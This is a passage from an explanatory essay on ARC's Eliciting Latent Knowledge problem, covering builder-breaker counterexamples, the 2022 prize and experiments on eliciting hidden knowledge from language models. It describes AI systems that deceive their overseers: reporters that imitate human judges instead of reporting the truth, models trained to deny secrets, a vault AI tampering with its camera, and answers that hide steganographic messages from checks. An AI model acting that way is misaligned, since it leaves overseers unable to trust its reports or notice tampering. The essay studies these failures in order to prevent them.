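This version also clarifies what a breaker is claiming. Demski uses the example of wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal. The breaker claims only that rewards can't rule out wireheading, though a reader of the alignment literature might conclude that researchers confidently predict it. An agent that aims at the reward signal itself would earn the same rewards in training. Demski counts the human simulator as another case of the same problem.

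Alex Turner, who had criticised the attempt to find a perfectly safe objective, objected in the comments that the game leads people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a tiny, contorted part of the possible solutions. He conjectured that if developers reward a network trained by imitation for approaching diamonds, and the early updates attach to its concept of a diamond, those updates will prevent a motive based on the training process from developing. A breaker tends to conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't work, because the reward doesn't rule out the bad motive. Turner would rather run experiments to find out which training conditions produce that motive.

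Demski agreed that a builder may test an assumption, but he is reluctant to rely on such tests because he doesn't see how to generalise confidently from today's systems to much more capable ones. He also argued that a large enough network already contains, by chance, some subnetworks that model the training process, so training would have to select against them. Turner answered that this argument would count against any loss function, even a perfect one. He expects early training to build simple features, which steer what the network learns later.

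Turner and Demski ended up closer to agreement than they began. Turner said he was criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, and Demski wrote that a measure of simplicity known to filter out models of the training process would largely remove his worry about deceptive systems. ELK would benefit from similar evidence that training tends to avoid human simulators. A builder could use that evidence if the game were played with probabilities, but somebody would have to get it first.

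### What experiments can test

A direct test of ELK would need a model that knows something its overseers can't check. But to score the test, somebody has to know the answer. Researchers either plant a fact in the model or give the experimenters an answer key that they withhold from the method being tested. Both approaches limit the test to facts that people can already put into words, so the case ARC worries about most, in which the model's concepts are alien, goes untested.

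Good results also provide little evidence about rare failures. If a reporter answered 1,000 independent questions correctly, its true error rate on similar questions could still be about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A search that chooses plans by the reporter's answers tends to find the errors. A bad result can be more informative, because it shows that a real network produces a failure people had only imagined.

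An early experimental approach came from Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses no labels. It pairs each question with the answer "yes" and the answer "no", reads the network's internal activations for both, and trains a simple probe to assign each a probability of being true. If those probabilities are p₊ and p₋, the training loss is

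(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 for everything. Training uses no human labels, so the probe can't learn to imitate them.

The method did better than simply asking the model on ten datasets, according to Canavan and colleagues. The experimenters knew the answers in those tests and had not planted them. But many things other than truth come in consistent opposites and so satisfy the loss, including what somebody believes, which a model can also represent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed that the probe could instead learn whether a statement agreed with the opinion of a character in the prompt, which is uncomfortably close to the human simulator.

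Mallen and colleagues (2023) took the planting approach. They trained "quirky" models to give wrong answers in contexts that carried a particular mark, and tested whether a probe could recover the right answer while the model gave the wrong one. Such a model has a correct answer for the probe to find because its developers trained it to err only in those contexts. The experiment therefore tests whether a probe can recover knowledge that the model's outputs hide, but only knowledge of a kind the experimenters already had.

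### Where the model does better than its judges

The closest experiment to ELK's real situation comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They start from the premise that pretrained models already represent concepts such as truthfulness and helpfulness, so training only has to draw them out. This amounts to a bet on shared abstractions. Their method searches for a set of labels D with a high score

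U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

where P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I(D) counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. The search starts with a few random labels, often eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs contradictions, and keeps changes that raise the score. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less and less often as it goes on.

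Training on labels from the search matched training on correct labels, both on questions about common misconceptions and on checking solutions to school mathematics problems. Wen and colleagues then chose a task that people do badly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the one the man wrote. Five annotators got 60% of the test examples right. The model reached 80% with labels from the search, the same as with correct labels.

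Nobody had deliberately given the model this ability. The annotators couldn't check the answers by reading the posts, but the experimenters could because the bloggers had stated their own gender. A reporter that simulated the annotators would have scored about 60%, so the method recovered the model's knowledge rather than human opinion. The 60% figure rests on 100 examples and could be off by about ten points, but is unlikely to be off by twenty. The annotators' labels were also perfectly consistent, so checking for contradictions could not have exposed their mistakes. The method had to rely on how well the labels predicted one another.

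Wen and colleagues also designed a test that they expected their method to fail. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than chance, since nothing in the model's concept of a good poem involves mentioning the sun. If "the diamond is really there" is not a prominent concept in the SmartVault's predictor, a search for coherent labels could miss it in the same way.

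In a larger trial, the researchers used the method to train a reward model and then an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. But the scores came from another reward model, so the comparison can't show whether the assistant was more honest about things its judges didn't know.

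### When something else stands out more than truth

Canavan and colleagues built their stress tests because they suspected that the usual datasets were too easy for these methods. They used Llama 3.1 models from 2024. They knew the answers throughout but withheld them from the methods. In their version of easy-to-hard generalisation, they trained a probe on labelled comparisons of which number is larger, hoping it would recognise truth on other subjects.

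In one test, a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two, so the effect seems to depend on how strongly the model represents the distraction. On statements from a political fact-checking site, the labels from nearly every method matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts, although the prompt asked about the facts. The exception was a group of methods that combined many probes.

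This result weakens the hope that honesty generalises. The probe could have found either politics or truth, and the easy training questions didn't determine which one it would track. But these particular tests used only the smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters.

Model size made a difference in another test, which involved detecting malicious sequences of computer commands. The training data were 99% or 100% safe, as an overseer's might be. Canavan and colleagues measured success by the chance that a method ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most methods scored no higher than 0.75. The probe trained on comparing numbers scored 0.67 with the small model but 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter one. It is remarkable that such trivial training transferred to computer security at all, and an optimist can reasonably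 hope that it will transfer better as models improve, though one comparison between two sizes is very weak evidence for that.

The last test mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements that have no agreed answer. The methods were about as confident on the politics as on the mathematics. ARC's narrow questions exclude value judgements, but an overseer would still want to know when a reporter has nothing to report, and these confidence scores wouldn't show that. Canavan and colleagues point out that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has an answer key.

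### Secrets and trained readers

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One, for instance, answers in ways that fit a female user but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. An auditor then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. The most effective were versions of prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

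The experimenters planted every one of these secrets. The results are useful for auditing because they show that auditors can uncover a secret even after the model denies it. They are less informative about translation because people could state each secret in plain words from the beginning, and prefilling only gets a model to say what it can already put into words.

Activation oracles are closer in design to ARC's reporter. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes them as language models that take in another model's activations and answer arbitrary questions about them. They learn from questions with known answers, as ARC's first reporter did. They generalised to quite different tasks, and could recover information that developers had added to a model by further training, even though they had not been trained on activations from any model altered in this way.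 This is encouraging evidence for easy-to-hard generalisation, although the facts were again planted.

Further training can also make an oracle worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used models that had learned to use a secret word without disclosing it. Oracles trained on these models' activations could develop blind spots for particular concepts. This matters for Christiano's plan to keep a reporter honest by updating it whenever the model changes, because adapting these oracles to a model made them less reliable, although their training was not the update procedure he wants.

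Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders, described in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), are trained without labelled answers. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, so there is no human answer to imitate. But the descriptions contain false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training doesn't make these claims less frequent, so a description can evidently be good enough to rebuild an activation from without being true. People could catch these errors because they had the text, but in the SmartVault they would have only the video.

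Training for honesty runs into the same ambiguity. Harris and colleagues propose training a model under oversight that ranges from poor to excellent, telling it how good the oversight is each time, and then asking it in deployment for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. If the model extrapolates to an evaluator who knows everything it knows, this would solve the problem. But it might extrapolate to the most careful human imaginable, who checks the camera's hundred known weaknesses but doesn't know about another one. Training can distinguish these two extrapolations only if it includes some cases that the most careful human would get wrong.

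### What a model is ready to put into words

The most direct evidence about translation comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They asked which of a model's internal states it is in a position to talk about. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words that the model produces now or later. For layer ℓ it computes

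J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the activation at that layer and h_final is the activation from which the model reads off its next word. The average covers a thousand prompts, to separate a general readiness to mention something from the needs of one context. Applied to a single activation, the lens gives a ranked list of words.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lists often included concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as a bug in code the model was reading. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these representations, the model could still speak fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations largely undid the improvement.

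Some of what the lens found was planted, such as the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model that developers had trained to write malicious code. Nobody had planted the words "fake" and "fictional", which appeared during a test of the model's behaviour, but the experimenters could confirm that the model was right because they knew it was a test.

If models do their hardest reasoning in concepts they are ready to put into words, then translation may be fairly easy where it matters most. A plan to fool the camera, for example, would probably take complex reasoning. But most of a model's representations are not concepts of this kind, and the model might never put into words a fact that it handles automatically.

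The lens can also only output words, because it ranks the model's vocabulary. It would produce a list even for a state that no word fits, so the lists alone are weak evidence that the model thinks in human concepts. The suppression experiments are better evidence, but they come from a model that learned from human writing and outputs words. The SmartVault's predictor outputs video, so the same calculation would show which images an internal state tends to produce, and the owner can already see the images.

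## Whether the counterexamples show progress

By early 2022 ARC had described more than twenty kinds of strategy for ELK, each with a way it could fail. That record could mean that ARC was getting closer to a solution, or that it kept running into the same obstacle. Looking at what each counterexample has to assume helps distinguish the two. A failed strategy has narrowed the problem if it would have worked on predictors on which earlier strategies failed, or if the reporter in its counterexample must do some honest translation. If that reporter is a lightly modified human simulator, the strategy has not narrowed the problem.

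Better labels did not separate the human simulator from the direct translator, so Christiano and colleagues turned to penalties. Training then minimises

loss = error on the labelled questions + λ · penalty

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. With perfect labels, only the penalty separates the two reporters. Unlike a label, a penalty can depend on how the reporter works inside. Christiano and colleagues tried five.

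### Size and speed

A human simulator has to contain a model of how a person understands the world, including how all the person's concepts relate to one another, whereas a translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. A penalty on complexity, for example on large parameter values, should therefore favour the translator.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the simulator takes 5 million bits to describe and the translator has to cover 200 concepts. If each definition takes 1,000 bits, the translator needs

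200 × 1,000 = 200,000 bits

and is 25 times smaller than the simulator. Now let the predictor grow, and represent the world in a way so remote from ours that each definition takes 50,000 bits:

200 × 50,000 = 10,000,000 bits

The simulator still takes 5 million bits, because the people it models haven't changed, and it is now half the size of the translator. The penalty favors the simulator once the translator needs more than 25,000 bits per concept.

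Christiano and colleagues also consider training a separate reporter for one kind of question, such as which places contain diamonds. The translator then needs only one definition, while a simulator still needs nearly the whole human model, because what people conclude about diamonds depends on many of their other beliefs. In the example, this raises the switching point from 25,000 bits per concept to about 5 million. One trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, because developers could require a general reporter to agree with it. But there is no known limit on the length of a definition. Christiano and colleagues imagine counting the people in a room with a predictor that works in rigid bodies, then in molecules, then atoms, then fields. They admit that this isn't realistic and couldn't go on forever, but other mismatches might have the same effect.

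The complexity penalty works on a modest predictor but fails on a large enough one. This narrows the problem to large predictors, which is awkward because the penalty stops working as AI becomes more capable.

Speed looks more promising. To answer even a simple question, the simulator has to run a person's inference from the video, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. The lookup gets slower as the predictor grows. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes and many of them bear on the answer, reading them all takes a lot of computation even if each one takes very little. But the simulator's computation can grow too, because inference in a person's model of the world can be extremely hard. The translator avoids that inference by reusing work the predictor had to do anyway.

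The breaker replies that the training questions may not be hard enough for this to matter. Many inference problems can't be solved in practice, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but they don't help the translator if the predictor can't solve them either. The translator needs questions that the predictor has settled, that people can label correctly, and that a simulator could work out only slowly. Christiano and colleagues don't know how to produce such questions, but they can't rule out that somebody will, and they found this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones. It left them with a fairly precise requirement for a dataset, which is more than they got from the failure of the complexity penalty.

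### Where the reporter looks

The predictor computes the predicted video last. A simulator has to read that video, while a translator can read the variables for the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier. The third penalty therefore counts all the computation that produced whatever the reporter reads. It also counts the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read only the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty.

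Suppose a thief steals the diamond behind a fake screen at minute 3, and the screen rips on camera at minute 9. If the predictor works forward through the episode, an honest reporter can say the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor reaches minute 3. The simulator needs about three times as much computation, because whether a person notices the theft depends on the rip at minute 9.

The breaker changes the order of events. The robber tampers with the camera at minute 2, so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens, and steals the diamond at minute 5 only if the theft will go unnoticed. At minute 2 it isn't clear whether the diamond will be stolen, but it is clear that nobody will believe it was. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be there or a person will think it is. In this episode it stops at minute 2 with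 the wrong answer, while an honest reporter has to continue to minute 5. If the shortcut ever saves time on the training questions, training can produce a reporter that uses it.

I think this is the most useful of the five failures. The winning reporter does more than simulate a human. It also checks for evidence that the diamond is really there, and that part of its work is direct translation. Christiano and colleagues suggest a way to extract the translator. If developers knew the reporter's shortcuts in advance, they could search for a translator that scores well when combined with them, then keep only the translator. Developers generally won't know the shortcuts, so they might instead use imitative generalization to give an assisted person whatever translator and shortcuts help to score well, and later ask that person to answer using only the translator.

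The idea depends on several unproven steps. The penalties have to improve enough that a typical bad reporter contains a translator, which Christiano and colleagues think is plausible but less than 50% likely. Imitative generalization also has to find the tricks about as well as gradient descent would, in a form that a person can use. But if they work, honesty would only have to be a useful part of the policy with the lowest penalty, rather than the whole policy, and Christiano and colleagues think that finding any task for which direct translation is the answer might be the hardest part of the problem.

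### A reporter that fits only one predictor

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would produce gibberish on a predictor that used those nodes for something else. A simulator needs only the nodes that hold the actions and the video, so it works with many predictors. The fourth penalty applies to reporters that work with many predictors. In practice, training would estimate the penalty by searching for a simpler predictor that is also consistent with the reporter's answers.

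There is a good reason for this odd rule. If people already know what the human model looks like, describing the translator also conveys a lot about the predictor. The predictor and translator together might then take fewer bits to describe than the predictor and simulator together, even if the translator alone is longer than the simulator.

The breaker's reporter stores a description of the predictor and spot-checks the predictor against it before each answer. It outputs nonsense if anything differs and otherwise answers as a person would. Because it works with only one predictor, it does as well on this penalty as a translator could, so the comparison again depends on size. In the earlier example, the translator had grown to 10 million bits and the simulator took 5 million. If the predictor takes 20 million bits to describe, the cheating reporter needs 25 million and is larger than the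 translator, but if the predictor takes only 1 million, the cheating reporter needs 6 million and is smaller.

This restricts the cases in which the breaker can win. A long translation is no longer enough, because the predictor must also have a short description. Christiano and colleagues think a predictor with a short description can still require a long translation. For example, a model of physics may track an enormous number of atoms that all follow the same few laws.

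One might object that a predictor must model people as well as atoms to forecast what people do, and so can't be simpler than the human model. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work. The simulator also contains a human model, so it compresses that part of the predictor just as well as the translator does, and the translator would still have to make up its disadvantage on the rest. They don't consider the question completely settled.

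Another suggestion is to compress the translator itself. Suppose the predictor represents the world as quarks. The reporter could record that a diamond is some arrangement of quarks that is rare, hard, sparkly and present in the Earth's mantle, then search for the arrangement that fits, rather than store the arrangement itself. A few facts might be enough to find it, and the result could be checked against everything else people know about diamonds. But the search must exclude functions that simulate a person, or it will find one of those, so the proposal still has to solve the original problem of choosing between a translator and a simulator. Training could look for the right restriction, but nobody knows whether a simple one exists.

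### Answers that don't fit together

The fifth penalty compares a reporter's answers across many episodes. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, some harmless-looking property of the vault's actions, such as repeated access to one location in memory, helps corrupt the camera. When the property is present, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault stopping the thief, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. People, who don't understand the property, give each outcome a 1% chance and expect the diamond to look safe only 2% of the time.

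| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond really safe | Both, if unrelated | Both, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | about 6% | less than 1% |

The simulator uses the predictor's forecast that the diamond will look safe half the time, and attributes those cases equally to tampering and successful defence, which a person finds equally likely. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the picture. Its answers are therefore negatively correlated even though the predictor treats the two events as independent, and training can penalise that correlation.

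The breaker then imagines a reporter that tries to look consistent. It starts with the simulator's answers, searches for correlations that would expose it, and adjusts the answers to cancel them. Choosing the direction of each adjustment requires identifying where people's expectations are wrong. A model of intermediate size might be enough for this, even though it seems to require many runs of the enormous predictor. If the human model has size N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N could expose many of the same errors with negligible compute. A reporter that overcorrected could even score better than the translator.

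Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the checks would determine the truth by themselves. They are much less sure that cheating is always fast, and call their argument far from watertight. A result in complexity theory gives some reason for hope. A weak examiner can verify much harder claims by questioning two powerful witnesses who can't communicate than by questioning one, because neither witness knows what the other has said. A reporter is in a somewhat similar position if it has no information about which other episodes its answer will be compared with.

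The five attempts changed ARC's view of where the difficulty was. At first its researchers thought the core problem was finding any training objective that favored the translator. Several of the penalties do that in the simplest cases. By the end of 2021 they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones.

### The 2022 prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited other people to play the builder. Its rules, in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, list the features that earlier counterexamples had relied on. Translation can be arbitrarily complex and slow, while simulating people can be arbitrarily simple and fast by comparison. What people will believe can become clear before the truth does. A huge predictor can have a short description. Tampering can be permanent, for example if someone disconnects the camera and the controls from the world and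 connects them to a convincing simulation, and it may have nothing in common with any tampering that people could detect.

An entry had to work in a world that had all these features at once, or show that some of them were impossible or contradicted each other. It won at least $5,000 if the breaker would have to assume something new to defeat it, even if it didn't solve ELK. ARC also gave smaller awards to four people for proposals they had made before the contest. Later entrants had to beat the counterexamples to those proposals too.

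The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000. Its *ELK prize results* gives the final figures as 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for $274,000 in all. ARC had offered $50,000 for a sufficiently promising idea that it hadn't considered, or one that took a new idea to break, but nobody received that much. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

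The honourable mentions went mainly to ideas that a modified human simulator could defeat. Some entrants proposed rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's state, since a simulator's answers depend only on the video and the actions. But a reporter can use the predictor's state as a random number to choose among stories that a person would find compatible with the video, so its answers vary without giving any information about the diamond.

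Other entrants tried to detect a model of human thinking inside the reporter, for example by testing whether its activations help another model predict what people will do. A reporter can evade this test if its program is scrambled so that nothing else can use its parts. Many researchers find it plausible that programs can be scrambled almost perfectly, and ARC thought that much cruder scrambling would defeat these entries.

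### Messages in the details

The most popular prize-winning idea was to make the reporter useful to a second AI. In the usual version, the second AI tries to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. True answers would help it because they carry a lot of information in a simple form, while random answers wouldn't.

False answers can also carry information through steganography, which means hiding a message in something innocuous. The reporter could hide the message in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Twenty unchecked yes-or-no answers can encode any of about a million (2²⁰) messages. ARC thought that the reporter would nearly always have opportunities like these, and gave only honourable mentions to entries that steganography defeated.

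Better entries took away the reporter's choice of words and required its answers to be consistent with each other. The reporter then has to hide its message in its choice of which complete, believable world to describe, perhaps using details that nothing else depends on, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers could avoid asking about the moon, but in any episode where tampering is possible, the video leaves many details open, including whether any tampering happened. These entries won prizes because ARC thought it was substantially more pessimistic to assume that a reporter could efficiently encode messages in such details.

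### Jumps and new modes

Another prize-winning idea exploited sudden changes in the simulator's answers. In its example, a robber raises a screen that shows a film of the undisturbed room. The first attempt takes a second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. By the tenth, raising the screen takes about two thousandths of a second and happens between two frames of the video. The simulator's answer switches from "the diamond is gone" on the ninth attempt to "the diamond is safe" on the tenth, while the translator's answer barely changes. Developers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes a little.

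This works only if similar states of the predictor represent similar situations. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters the list but greatly changes what it describes, so the translator's answers should change abruptly. Asking for a smoother representation may not help, since the world itself has abrupt changes. A slight difference in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

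Several entries limited how much of the predictor's state the reporter could read. If the reporter chooses what to read, the counterexample of the robber who tampers first still defeats these entries in almost the same way. If developers choose in advance, the translator may be unable to find what it needs. For example, a predictor that keeps a list of claims in its own internal language may store a fact in a different place each time, depending on which other claims it has recorded.

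Related entries compressed the predictor's state first, hoping to keep the facts about the diamond and lose the details of the video. But the compressor could simulate a person, work out which answers that person would consider likely, and store only those. The most obvious way of doing this would take an impossible amount of computation, because the compressor would have to go through every possible world, so the breaker has to assume that some approximation takes much less. ARC expected a real compressor to translate in some places and simulate people in others.

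Abram Demski proposed a causal test in which developers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that reverses one of the reporter's answers, rerun the rest of the prediction, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers have changed sensibly. The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that monitors one small part of the predictor's state as a signal. While the signal is normal, the reporter simulates a person looking at the video. If somebody alters the signal, the reporter decodes the alteration as an instruction to answer as if some other fact were true. Altering the signal is a smaller change than altering the predictor's representation of a diamond, so the test selects it, and the reporter's other answers then look sensible.

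The proposal to train a sequence of reporters is close to Christiano's answer to Soares, in which the reporter changes along with the model. For a simple enough predictor, honest translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. If each later predictor differs only slightly from the last, updating the translator might always be easier than replacing it with a simulator. ARC connects this with a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because it needs only small updates.

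ARC's counterexample is a predictor that gradually acquires a second way of predicting the world. In the Game of Life, one can predict by following cells or by following the larger patterns that move across the grid. A predictor could average the two methods, giving the new one a weight of only 1% at first. The predictions then change smoothly, but the translator suddenly needs a second dictionary. With the earlier figures, that dictionary would take 10 million bits and a simulator for the new method only 5 million, so the likely result is a reporter that translates some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates people for the rest. The counterexample assumes that there are no useful halfway points between the two methods. It also assumes that the predictor gains too little from translating between them to learn to do so, since the reporter could learn from that translation.

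Another proposal was to have the predictor use a model of human thinking for part of its computation. The predictor would supposedly have to describe the situation truthfully to get useful results. But it might get more useful results by describing a fictional room where a computer is running a calculation it needs.

Other entrants wanted to train the reporter on answers from increasingly careful human judges, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. But the reporter could learn to imitate a judge slightly more careful than any in the training set. Labelling each answer with the judge's level of care makes this imitation harder, but the reporter might then learn how the data depend on the label and behave unpredictably when given a level that never occurred in training. Harris and colleagues' 2026 proposal has the same ambiguity.

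### What the failures had in common

The breaker normally assumes that simulating people is simpler and faster than translating. The table separates the counterexamples that needed a further assumption from those that needed only this one or a counterexample ARC already had. ARC calls the further assumption new in two cases, messages in free details and compression. For the others, the last column follows from how the counterexample works.

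| Strategy | What defeats it | New assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise complexity | Simulator smaller than the translator | Source of the premise about simplicity |
| Penalise computation | Simulator that answers quickly | No training question requires hard inference |
| Penalise downstream variables | Robber who tampers first | People's beliefs can be predictable before the truth is |
| Penalise fitting many predictors | Simulator that memorises the predictor | A huge predictor can have a short description |
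| Penalise inconsistency | Simulator that cancels suspicious correlations | An intermediate model exposes people's errors cheaply |
| Reward varied answers | Simulator that picks stories at random | None |
| Penalise usefulness for predicting people | Scrambled simulator | None |
| Help a second AI | Messages in wording or unchecked answers | None |
| Help a second AI, with stricter checks | Messages in free details | Such details can carry messages efficiently |
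| Require continuity | Predictor that stores sentences | Similar states can mean very different things |
| Read little, chosen by the reporter | Robber who tampers first | None |
| Read little, chosen in advance | Facts that move around | Facts have no predictable location |
| Compress the predictor's state | Compressor that simulates people | The best compression has a cheap approximation |
| Test cause and effect | Coded signal | Facts have no predictable location |
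| Train a sequence of reporters | Second way of predicting | No useful halfway points |
| Use a human model as a helper | Fictional computer | Fiction can extract more work than truth |
| Extrapolate from careful judges | Imitation of a more careful judge | None |

The number of strategies eliminated is a poor measure of progress. Five of the twelve kinds of contest entry in the table failed because of a counterexample the breaker already had. Such a failure shows only that the entrant hadn't dealt with a known difficulty, and many more like it would add very little. The number of people who tried is also weaker evidence than it seems. They had all read the same report and its suggestions, so their agreement with ARC about what to try doesn't show that few other approaches exist.

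ARC advised entrants to expect a very general counterexample from the breaker, in which the model simply chooses whatever output minimises the loss. If the loss depends only on answers that people can check, a reporter can always minimise it by giving answers that pass the checks, whether or not they are true. This is why ARC suspected that better data alone couldn't solve ELK. It also means that many proposals failed for the same reason: nothing in the loss referred to what the predictor knew. Wentworth had argued that researchers should look for the recurring bottleneck behind many failures, and this seems to be a good candidate.

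Counterexamples that needed a new assumption are better evidence of progress, because each one identifies something a solution must handle. A builder now knows, for instance, that a reporter can't rely on facts having a fixed place in the predictor. The contest's rules made these discoveries cumulative. A winning entry had no known failure in worlds with the features already listed, so the breaker could defeat it only by adding a new feature. This doesn't prove that the entry works in every world without that feature, but it narrows the problem in a way the five original penalties didn't, because ARC mostly tested those one at a time.

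The number of prizes overstates this narrowing. *ELK prize results* lists sixteen winning individuals or teams under the idea of helping a second AI and thirteen under all the other ideas combined, so more than half of the winning entries led to roughly one new assumption. ARC also said that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

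Several partial successes could still be useful in combination. If Christiano and colleagues had to deal with ELK at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if *any* of them reported tampering. The tampering would then go unnoticed only if every reporter failed. A reporter that imitates people is unlikely to raise an alarm that no person would raise, so an alarm from even a minority of reporters deserves attention, provided that nobody has trained them to be alarming or to disagree for its own sake.

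As with Demski's coins, adding reporters helps much less if their failures aren't independent. Most of the counterexamples share a premise that gives the reporters a common way to fail. If simulation is so much easier than translation on 20% of plausible predictors (an invented figure) that every penalty fails there, adding more reporters of the same kind can't bring the failure rate below 20%.

ARC had hoped the contest would produce either a strategy with no counterexample or a single test case that defeated every strategy, but it produced neither. If a test case with one fixed list of features had defeated all 197 proposals, that would have been some evidence of a fundamental obstacle. Instead, entrants kept submitting proposals that could be defeated only by adding features to the list, although no proposal survived the additions.

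Doubters can fairly reply that the central difficulty barely changed. A builder still has to make honest translation take less computation than imitating people, or make it a necessary part of any strategy that takes little computation, whatever the predictor is like. This states the old question of how to point at a diamond in an unfamiliar model more precisely, because it compares two amounts of computation that researchers can estimate in a toy case. But the contest couldn't show how often imitation actually takes less computation, because its rules let the breaker assume that it does unless an entrant could show this to be impossible.

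## How ARC judged its progress and restated the problem

ARC's researchers estimated their chances of success, so their expectations can be compared with what followed. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story. That December, he and his colleagues gave a 50% chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case and a 25% chance of major progress on it within a year. They hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be well on the way to solving ELK, or would at least clearly understand what makes it difficult.

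These figures were informal estimates. Christiano wrote that his came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions", which he thought could justify 50% but not confidence. He would have given a much lower number ten years earlier, but since then he had found possible ways past one obstacle after another, most recently imitative generalization. One big reason for doubt was how imprecise the problem was. Nobody had settled what counts as a plausible story, or which facts about the world a strategy may rely on.

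The estimates for alignment and for ELK fit together. If every successful strategy has to solve ELK, then

P(the rest is solvable | ELK is solvable) = P(alignment is solvable) / P(ELK is solvable)

which lies between 0.25/0.5 and 0.5/0.5, or 50% and 100%. ARC never combined the two estimates in this way, but the result matches its claim that ELK holds much of the difficulty.

By the end of 2022 ARC had a new plan for ELK but no solution. In its 2024 overview, ARC said it was no longer pursuing most of the approaches from 2021. Nobody knows yet whether the new plan works, so it is too early to say whether it was major progress.

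A missed 25% forecast is no embarrassment, but it should lower the 50% estimate. Suppose that major progress was possible only if worst-case ELK is solvable. A 25% chance overall then means a 50% chance if it is solvable, and after a year without major progress the probability of solvability falls to

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 33%

After four such years the estimate would be about 6%. That is much too low, because people try their best ideas first and because ARC spent most of those years on tools it thought it needed before returning to ELK. Someone who counts the new plan as major progress has no reason to lower the estimate.

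Christiano would also have counted it as a victory if, after every strategy failed, he could combine the failure stories into one account of why alignment might be impossible. Such an account could show what extra assumptions a working strategy needs. ARC didn't produce such an account either. In 2021 its researchers wrote that it was no longer clear to them whether there was any fundamental difficulty at all. A year later they could name the step of their plan most likely to fail, which clarified the plan but didn't explain why ELK is hard.

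### From reasons to heuristic arguments

In 2021, ARC was most excited about favouring reporters whose answers are consistent for the right reasons, which required defining what a reason is. ARC began work on a definition in its 2022 paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which studies heuristic arguments. These are weaker than proofs, and a new consideration can overturn them.

ARC compares them with the explanations that interpretability researchers look for inside networks, but ARC wants a mathematical definition, so that a computer can find explanations and use them automatically. ARC thinks proof, the obvious standard, is too strict to be feasible for neural networks.

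A small logic circuit in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how a heuristic argument can improve. The circuit takes three bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and computes

(x₁ ∧ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∧ x₃)

where ∧ means "and". The simplest heuristic, mean propagation, works forward through the circuit and treats the inputs to each gate as unrelated. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so the estimate for the whole circuit is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because the output is 1 whenever all three bits are 1. The estimate is too low because x₂ appears in both brackets, which makes them more likely to be true together. Pointing this out adds a covariance of 1/16, which corrects the estimate:

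1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8

The presumption is that two things are unrelated until somebody shows a connection, and the connection is the explanation.

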